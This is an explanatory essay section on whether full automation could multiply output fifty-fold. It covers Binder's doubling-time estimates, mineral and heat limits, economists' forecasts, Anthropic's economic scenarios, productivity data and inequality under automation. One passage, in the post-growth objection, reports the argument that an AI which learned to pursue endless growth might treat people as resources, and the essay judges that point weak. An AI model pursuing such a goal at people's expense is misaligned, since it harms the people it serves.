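The textbook economy in the section on growth theory grew by only 3 percent a year after full automation, mainly because it reinvested a fifth of its output. If it reinvested everything, it would grow by 35 percent a year. Binder's economy grows even faster because it makes almost no houses or consumer goods and concentrates on industries that build more equipment. Machinery makes up 17 percent of its output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today.

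The result does not depend on peculiarities of the American economy. With free labour, the same method gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries. (Binder excludes Britain and Ireland because their data are unreliable.) The result depends more on the cost of robots than Binder (2026) suggests in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter essay for general readers. The essay says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would make no significant difference, but in the series the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

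### Starting from today's economy

No existing economy has this mix of industries. Suppose that 240 of the 300 machines in the two-industry example make consumer goods and have to keep doing so. That leaves 60 to make steel and machines, and at first most of what they build replaces worn-out equipment. The total number of machines then takes more than six years to double, but less than two and a half years to double again.

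Binder's second part finds the same pattern in the American data. If people reinvested half of output and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years, then double again in another 2.3 years. Factories could build tens of millions of robots in the first few years. Energy grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

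Construction delays would have a limited effect on the doubling time. Most factories take one or two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Even if every new building stood idle for two years, the doubling time with factories running day and night would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

Microchips are a more serious worry. Commenters on the first part of the series argued that the most advanced chip factories might be too complex to copy every year at any level of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not investigated them in detail. Input-output tables cannot settle this because they average many products together, which could hide a single machine that nobody can make quickly. A shortage of that machine would limit production even though the average chip is cheap.

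Binder also thinks growth could be much faster than in the table. In the third part, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months if industry dropped everything that exists for human workers, such as offices, and built cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. Some methods from 1947 would also help. Steel mills then, for example, used more workers and less machinery, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap.

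The fourth part describes a solar power system that could in about ten days generate as much energy as was used to make it, even with 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Its panels are thin plastic films that last for a year. The system and the factories that make its panels could double in as little as two or three weeks. But the design exists only on paper, and Binder worked it out with help from the AI model Claude. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to reproduce.

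### Minerals, fuel and heat

Iron and aluminium are plentiful enough for an economy many times larger than today's, but copper is scarcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the solar panels in their ocean example would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits. They answer that the Earth's crust contains 132 trillion tonnes. But nearly all of that is single atoms trapped in ordinary rock, and Binder cites estimates that extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as mining copper from ore.

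Substituting more abundant metals is a better answer to scarcity. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. A few rarer metals, such as the dysprosium in strong magnets, have no equally good replacement, so some products would get more expensive or perform worse.

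Oil would run short first. Building the equipment and structures for an economy five times as large would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels with current methods, and only about 1.5 trillion remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would take 1.5 years to double, compared with 0.9 on fossil fuels, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours of storage is not nearly enough. The row for costlier mining and energy in the table above therefore seems too optimistic. If delays and consumption slowed the solar economy in the same proportion as the fossil one, it would double about every three and a half years.

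Heat sets a harder limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* explains that if energy use kept growing at its historical pace, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source. The physicist Tom Murphy made this calculation to show that such growth has to stop, and UC San Diego Today's *Outer Limits* notes that he did not mean it as a prediction. If energy use doubled every year, this would take about 14 years.

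Solar power largely avoids the problem, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, though dark panels do absorb more of it than pale desert. But generating Shulman's 10<sup>16</sup> watts from fission or fusion would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* includes this heat in a growth model and finds that growth lasts only if people do something about it. They could move the industries that use the most power into space, where about 2 billion times as much sunlight is available.

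### Permission and demand

Governments might prevent rapid growth even if nothing physical does. Planning rules already restrict housing in San Francisco and New York, at great economic cost. Binder and Shulman reply that some country would allow the factories, grow enormously rich and put pressure on the rest to follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument.

The argument is strong for the long run but weaker for any particular decade. A permissive country would have to import its first robots and chips, and only a few countries make the most advanced ones, so those countries could delay it for years if they agreed to. A commenter on Forethought's podcast episode with Binder objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This objection is fair and applies to all the estimates in this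 section.

Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others suggested that governments or companies might use the output for an arms race or huge building projects. Output like that could double every year for a long time without improving anyone's life.

People could still make good use of much more than is produced today, though. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, people might care more about the quality of goods than the quantity.

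Physical output can also grow much faster than GDP. American farming became so productive, and food so cheap, that farming now accounts for less than 1 percent of GDP, and the same could happen to factories run by robots. Binder therefore does not convert the results into GDP, and a yearly doubling of steel and machinery does not imply 100 percent economic growth.

### The post-growth objection

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and try instead to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. Humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits scientists have proposed for damage such as climate change, nutrient pollution and species loss. Economic activity has always required energy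 and materials, so O'Neill and colleagues think explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.

They don't expect efficiency to solve the problem, because of the rebound effect. When a factory uses less energy to make something, the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it, which cancels out some or all of the energy saved.

Output can grow while its inputs become cleaner. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have roughly halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than three-quarters. Part of that improvement came from importing goods made in other countries, but most of it did not, and solar panels and electric vehicles could take it much further. However, a fifty-fold rise in output would require the damage per unit of output to fall by 98 percent just to keep total damage at its current level. That may be achievable for carbon dioxide but would be much harder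 for mining and land use, since every new factory and solar farm takes up land.

O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, which would prevent the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more energy or materials in total. Living standards could still rise under a cap, because better medicine or software may need few extra materials. But steel and machinery could not keep doubling every year once the economy reached the limit.

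O'Neill and colleagues also argue that pursuing growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. Companies that compete for profit have reasons to neglect safety, and an AI that learned to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources to use up. The point about competition is convincing, although states can race for military reasons even when they care little about GDP, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The other point is weaker, because developers do not train AI systems to maximise GDP, and O'Neill and colleagues offer no evidence that a system developed in a growing economy would adopt growth as its own goal.

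They favour specialised AI tools under human control rather than systems that act on their own. This would probably rule out the self-building factories that all these estimates assume, so it would avoid some of the danger but also lose much of the potential gain in output.

### What a fifty-fold gain would require

If energy use rose fifty-fold along with income, the world would need about 900 trillion watts. Binder's panels could supply that from 22 million square kilometres, which is 15 percent of all land and more than the area of Russia. Using the one-year plastic film would take about 1.5 billion tonnes of plastic a year, roughly three times current world production, so longer-lasting panels would be better once growth slowed. Generating the same power from nuclear energy would use much less land but would warm the planet a little under half as much as doubling carbon dioxide does.

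If each doubling took between 2.2 and 3.5 years, the fifty-fold rise would take 12 to 20 years, plus a few more for the slow start. Even then, the power supply would be less than a tenth of Shulman's budget.

**A fifty-fold gain on Earth is therefore physically possible within a few decades of full automation**, though the environmental damage could be severe. Physical limits don't determine whether machines will learn to do all the necessary work, or whether governments will let them. They also don't determine how much of the output would be homes and hospitals rather than weapons, which would depend largely on who owned the robots.

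## Forecasts, scenarios and economic data so far

Physical limits may allow a fifty-fold gain within a few decades of full automation, but most economists expect American economic growth to stay near its usual rate even if AI improves very quickly. Anthropic's scenarios range from almost no change to growth of 15 percent a year by 2030. The economic data so far are consistent with either end of that range.

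### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls. But only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it.

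Each person gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outdo any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk, and write a prize-worthy book and then negotiate the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI matches the cost and reliability of people today, but businesses need not have adopted it.

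On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. The AI experts were barely more optimistic about the technology. They gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 62 percent, compared with the economists' 61, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

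The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with for the late 2020s, but only slightly above the recent average of 2.4 percent. The table shows the median forecasts for the late 2040s. Its last column assumes that growth stays at the rapid-progress rate. Because the forecasts are for total GDP, the column also assumes that population grows by 0.3 percent a year.

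| Group | Growth overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid | Years to a fifty-fold gain if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 125 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 108 |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 95 |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 80 |

At the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent, a fifty-fold gain would take about 180 years. Rapid progress would shorten that by half a century, but hardly anyone now alive would see the whole gain. Growth would then be a little slower than the 4 percent a year averaged in the boom after the Second World War. Even at 9.3 percent, the top of the AI experts' range, a fifty-fold gain would take about 45 years. No group's median forecast was close to explosive growth.

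### Disagreement about AI and about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. About 79 percent came from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario for AI progress, and 5 percent from uncertainty about which scenario would happen. The rest came from disagreement between economists, almost all of it over how much growth a given level of AI would bring (16 percent of the total) rather than how fast AI would progress (0.3 percent).

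This seems to contradict Cunningham, but the result depends heavily on who answered. The economists disagreed widely about AI progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.0 percent with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, so this disagreement could have only a small effect on their overall forecasts. It would have a much larger effect among people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 30 percent.

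The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured machines slightly better than people while another pictured machines far beyond them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could be disagreement about AI, but they think the effect is small because participants' written explanations described fairly similar technology.

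### Knowledge or anchoring

The economists gave sensible reasons for expecting little change. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Power stations and data centres take years to build, the population is ageing, and trade wars or political unrest could cancel out some of the gains. Several economists pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. The record since 1870 supports them. The superforecasters, who have proved their skill on other questions, reached similar conclusions.

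Karger and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, may explain the low forecasts, because the survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside each question. Several of the answers support this explanation.

Under rapid progress, the economists forecast growth of 3.3 percent in the late 2020s and only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, nearly two decades after machines have overtaken people at most tasks. This small rise suggests that slow adoption is not the main obstacle, since growth should pick up once businesses catch up. Tasks that still need people could hold growth down for that long, and some economists mentioned such bottlenecks.

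The economists' forecasts also imply that AI would help surprisingly little when people use it. With rapid progress, they expected workers to use AI for 24 percent of working hours in 2030. They also expected total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for increases in labour and capital, to grow by 2 percent a year instead of about 1, adding an extra 5 percent over five years. If human work accounts for 60 percent of the cost of production, AI would need to make those hours only about 40 percent more productive to produce that gain. Today's tools achieve about as much in some trials, yet the scenario describes machines that surpass people at most tasks. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions.

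The income forecasts are even harder to reconcile. Under rapid progress, the economists expected the economy to more than double by 2050, but the median household's income to rise only 24 percent above its 2023 level, to $100,000. For both to happen, pay would have to become much more unequal, in addition to the fall in the labour share that they predicted. Many forecasters seem to have extended each historical trend separately.

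Forecasts of AI itself also depend on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when every occupation could be automated, and the median answer was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same event, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong.

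The economists' forecasts are probably a good guide to growth if AI spreads as earlier technologies did. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, since few of the people surveyed seem to have worked through what it would mean. Answers from a related panel in February 2026 also suggest this, because its members thought rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents had but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

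### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which presents a model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if businesses expect the technology to transform their work. Some of the model's inputs come from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI. However, the extreme scenario would make poor advertising, because 12 percent of American workers are unemployed in it. Korinek and colleagues also published a tool that lets anyone change the model's assumptions.

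They start with how much human work AI can affect, how often people use AI for that work, and how much more productive each use makes it. The three scenarios assume different values for 2030:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
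| Share of all human work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | about 2% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the results follow from simple arithmetic. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of human work. The model measures gains in natural logarithms, so a 123 percent gain enters as 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by that 30 percent and by labour's 60 percent share of income gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 14 percent, close to the model's exact figure of 13 percent. Higher productivity makes new equipment more profitable, so firms invest more, and the extra capital raises the total gain in GDP to 32 percent.

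Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. The model yields 15 percent growth if AI improves and spreads as fast as the extreme scenario assumes, but it cannot show whether that will happen.

If growth stayed at 15.4 percent, a fifty-fold gain would take about 26 years. The model gives no reason to expect growth to stay that high, because its AI does only the mental work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62 percent of the workforce. If AI did all of that work with the same 123 percent gain, a rough extension of the arithmetic suggests that GDP would approximately double. Growth would then fall back unless AI kept getting better at that work, robots took over physical work or research sped up greatly. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

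They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. About half expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the tasks it can do.

Korinek and colleagues then ran their model on the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question it required. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. That implies average growth of between 3 and 4 percent a year over the late 2020s. Members of the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues predicted 2.4 percent for the same period when asked about growth directly. The surveys took place at different times, and the model includes some assumptions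 that did not come from the respondents, but the gap is another sign that people do not take their beliefs about AI into account when they forecast growth.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Even with the investment this would attract, a fifty-fold gain would still take nearly two centuries, only about ten years less than it otherwise would.

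Acemoglu's arithmetic is similar to that of Korinek and colleagues. He treated about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or less than 5 percent of all tasks. Automation would cut the total cost of each by an average of about 14 percent, so the whole economy would gain roughly 0.7 percent over the decade.

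Korinek and colleagues note that even their modest scenario has a slightly larger effect than this. In the extreme scenario, AI does more than six times as large a share of the work, in less than half the time, with a much bigger gain from each use. So the gap between these estimates comes mainly from different assumptions about AI and its adoption, much as Cunningham argued.

Acemoglu's assumptions date from the first years of chatbots. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from early experiments with writing and customer support. He also left out any speed-up of science. His estimate is a reasonable calculation of what the AI of 2023 could do if it spread slowly, but it has little bearing on systems that can complete whole projects.

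### Output and productivity so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) calls the fastest pace in three years. An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, the rate was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 and just over 2 percent in each of the next two quarters. Over those four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.2 percent, which is ordinary.

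The estimate for the third quarter may also change. The government first put growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the revision to new data on software prices. Another estimate is due on 23 December.

Spending on AI contributed to growth. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But a new data centre adds to GDP while people build it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. Investment figures also overstate the effect, because many of the chips come from abroad and the government subtracts imports from GDP, as Zahn explains in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to investment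 and the same amount to imports, so buying it adds nothing to American GDP.

Productivity is a better test of whether AI helps people produce more. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The Bureau published this figure before GDP was revised upward, so the figure may rise by a few tenths of a point.

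US labour productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI may account for part of that improvement, but the later period begins three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the earlier one includes the financial crisis. Productivity growth slowed from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, on the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. People were using AI more over that time, so the recent pattern does not look like a growing boost from AI.

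A single quarter of productivity data is almost useless for judging whether technology is raising living standards. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent but was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

### Experiments on AI at work

Studies of particular jobs often find much larger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best ones gained very little.

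In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were far weaker than today's, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

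Small gains can disappear in a normal working day. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records of their pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but their pay and hours did not change noticeably. A worker who finishes a report early may have to wait for a colleague's approval or take longer over the next task.

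Korinek and colleagues reviewed trials and data from firms that use AI heavily, and settled on a gain of 35 to 57 percent for each use. Researchers at Anthropic estimated a roughly fivefold gain from conversations with Claude. But that figure relies on Claude's estimate of how long the work would have taken without it, and leaves out the time people later spend checking and correcting the result.

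### AI research as an early case

Larger gains are most likely to appear at AI companies, because their staff use the newest models for work that the models do well. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate is still the best evidence that AI speeds up its own development, though much of the supporting data is secret. However, useful work may not increase as fast as test scores.

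In the model by Korinek and colleagues, faster research hardly affects the economy before 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas accumulate slowly. They consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out important ways AI could help build better AI, including the feedback loops that produce explosive growth in the model by Davidson, Korinek and colleagues.

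Faster AI research could still raise output before 2030 by helping AI take on more kinds of work sooner. In the scenarios, the pace at which AI takes on new work is an assumption and does not depend on how much research AI does. If METR's finding reflects a lasting change, the higher scenarios become more plausible, although businesses would still need time to adopt better systems.

### Why rapid progress can leave growth unchanged

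AI can improve quickly for years without visibly affecting national statistics, because people still do very little of their work with it. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to census data cited by Korinek and colleagues, but most used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. If the gains matched those found in trials, this would have raised total factor productivity by only about 0.3 percent in total, a third the size of one revision to a single quarter's annual growth rate.

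If the share of work done with AI doubled every year and the gain from each use stayed the same, AI would add about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Economists would probably miss the first year's effect and disagree about the second's. For the same reason, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027.

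New technology can reduce measured productivity at first. Firms pay staff to learn new systems and reorganise their work before they have anything extra to sell. Bottlenecks such as signatures and site visits also limit what better AI models can add, and free help from chatbots adds almost nothing to measured GDP.

Ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against a later acceleration, but they don't support one either, since most technologies that have little effect at first never transform the economy.

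### Readings that would point to modest or extreme change

The share of work done with AI should give the earliest indication of which scenario is unfolding. To reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent by 2030, it would have to double about every ten months from mid-2026. Doubling every fourteen months would lead to the substantial scenario, and doubling a little less often than every two years would lead to the modest one. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI would miss most of this growth, because a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for one task or a thousand.

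The productivity gain from each use of AI also matters. It stays at 35 percent in the modest scenario, while in the extreme one AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it. Repeated trials of complete jobs, including the time spent checking results, would show which scenario is closer to reality. Trials of isolated tasks would probably overstate the gain.

Growth statistics would confirm the change later. A full year of growth above 5 percent would be strong evidence of at least substantial change. The fastest year of the 1990s technology boom reached 4.7 percent, and the United States has not grown faster than 5 percent since the 1970s except when recovering from a recession. The evidence would be stronger if productivity also rose and growth continued after spending on data centres levelled off. If growth is still close to 2 percent in 2029 even though people use AI for a tenth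 of their work, the sceptics will have been right about AI's effects as well as its timing.

None of these readings would show that a fifty-fold gain was coming, because people still do the physical work even in the extreme scenario. A steep fall in the hours of human work needed to build a house or care for a hospital patient would be a better sign.

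## Models and data on who would receive the gains

Average income could rise fifty-fold while most people gain nothing. For example, an economy might have 100 people who each earn $60,000 a year in wages. Ten of them also own all the machines and buildings, which bring each owner another $400,000 a year, so average income is $100,000. If robots then raise total output fifty-fold and wages stay the same, average income reaches $5 million, but the ten owners receive nearly $50 million each and the other 90 people still earn $60,000.

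In this economy, the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, falls from 60 percent to 1.2 percent. Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so pay can rise even when the share falls. If output per worker rose fifty-fold and the labour share fell from 60 to 10 percent, average pay would be about eight times as high. With the same growth in output, pay would fall only if the share dropped below 1.2 percent.

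In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise but the labour share falls because output grows faster than pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would now raise wages and lower the labour share, although it might also increase inequality and cut pay in some industries.

### The labour share today

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that owners of capital in rich countries have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income, and workers the rest. In American businesses outside farming, the owners' share has recently been as high as 44 percent.

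Economists disagree about how much of the decline in the labour share is real. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, cites work that finds no decline when the accounting rules are kept the same over time. The labour share is hard to measure partly because a self-employed plumber's income is part pay and part return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it.

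AI can explain very little of the decline in the labour share so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people do 1.4 percent of work with AI. Even if firms had stopped paying for that work and kept the money, the labour share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Imas said that studies of the whole American job market showed almost no effect from AI, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior programmers.

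Wealth could respond sooner, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect. Gioino (2026) reports in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* that the world's billionaires hold a record $15.1 trillion, and that 29 of them own a quarter of it. Hopes for AI may account for part of the record, but fortunes also grow for many other reasons.

### What happens to wages when machines can do every job

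Full automation would almost certainly shrink the labour share, but wages could rise, stagnate or collapse. Three simple formulas show why. In each, *K* is the number of robots, *L* is the number of workers, and employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. Each example starts with *K* and *L* equal to 1, then adds robots until output *Y* has risen fifty-fold.

| Relation between robots and people | Output | Wage afterwards | Labour share afterwards |
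|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can produce everything, but people still add something different | *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)<sup>2</sup> | 7 times higher | 7% |
| Robots and people are interchangeable | *Y* = *K* + *L* | Unchanged | 1% |
| They are interchangeable, and land is scarce | *Y* = √(*K* + *L*) | 98% lower | 0.01% |

In the last case, robots take up so much of the available land that an extra worker adds almost nothing to output. That would probably take a long time, since natural resources now account for only about 5 percent of world income. But wages could also fall without any shortage of land. If driverless lorries returned 40 percent a year, nobody would buy a lorry that needed a human driver and returned only 10 percent. The remaining drivers would have to use older equipment and would produce less.

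Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh modelled the race between automation and investment. In their model, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines eventually do every task. Wages can also collapse before then, if machines displace workers faster than investors build the equipment that would give those workers something else to do.

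Average pay can also hide a shortage of jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks and assumes that a firm can replace the worker only when machines can do all of them. If machines can do a share β of tasks, chosen independently, they can take over a fraction β<sup>*n*</sup> of jobs with *n* core tasks. Of jobs with ten core tasks, 65 percent survive when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. At 99 percent, fewer than 10 percent survive, and at 99.9 percent, only 1 percent do. The few people still employed might be very well paid even as total wages fell almost to zero.

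### Trammell and Patel on inequality without limits

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. Many economists replied that capital accumulation limits itself, because as the rich buy more machines, each machine has fewer people to run it and earns less, while workers become more productive and their pay rises.

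Trammell and Patel accept that this reply is right about the past. They cite a review of 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. But they think Piketty will be right about the future, because robots could replace the people who run the machines. More capital would then no longer raise wages or push returns down, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

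The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and all capital earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

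They expect the real figure to be higher still, because poorer Americans who own anything mostly own houses, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares are much more concentrated. Suppose that output rises fifty-fold, that all income goes to shareholders in proportion to what they held in 2023, and that governments redistribute nothing:

| American households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned shares | Average income, in multiples of today's national average |
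|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 2,700 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 217 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 7.5 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 1 |

The poorest half would receive, on average, as much as the average American does now, so many of them would be better off. But the 42 percent of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would get nothing.

The gaps would then widen. Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital that returns 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests 50 percent. After 30 years, the first family is eight times as rich as the second. Someone who falls behind today can still earn a good wage or start a company, but under full automation, AI systems owned by existing investors would start the companies. Small savers might also miss the best investments, because the public cannot buy shares in private firms, which now hold 19 percent of American corporate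 capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, especially those who saved the most. They think a steeply progressive tax on capital, enforced worldwide, would be nearly the only way to prevent this.

### The economic objections

Capital's share of income could rise without approaching 100 percent. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that people keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Advanced AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year as better models appear. If savers also want 3 percent for waiting, capital has to earn 33 percent a year. If the return falls below that as capital grows, people stop adding to it and workers keep some of the income. With a labour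 share of 20 percent and a fifty-fold rise in output, average pay would be about 17 times today's.

Capital might meet that condition for quite a while. Binder estimates that automated industry would double in 1.2 to 1.5 years if it reinvested everything, which implies returns above 50 percent a year. Shortages of land or energy would eventually push returns down, but much of the income would then go to the owners of land and energy. Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, but workers could lose most of their share without it falling to zero.

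Albrecht also objects that taxing capital could hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means an investment has to earn 10 percent before tax. Firms then invest less, workers have less equipment and wages fall. Dorrell cites a study of Britain by economists at the International Monetary Fund, in which a 15 percent tax on capital income cost households more than twice as much income as it raised in revenue. This is a serious argument against high capital taxes while most people live on wages. It matters much less once wages are negligible, although the tax would still slow growth.

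The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), doubts that capital will soon be close to a perfect substitute for labour. He adds that cheap AI services raise real wages, and that an owner who could produce everything would gain nothing by hoarding the output. Prices would have to fall until other people could buy. Lower prices would help people with some income but not those with none, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital*, and rich owners could trade with each other or use their output to build more robots.

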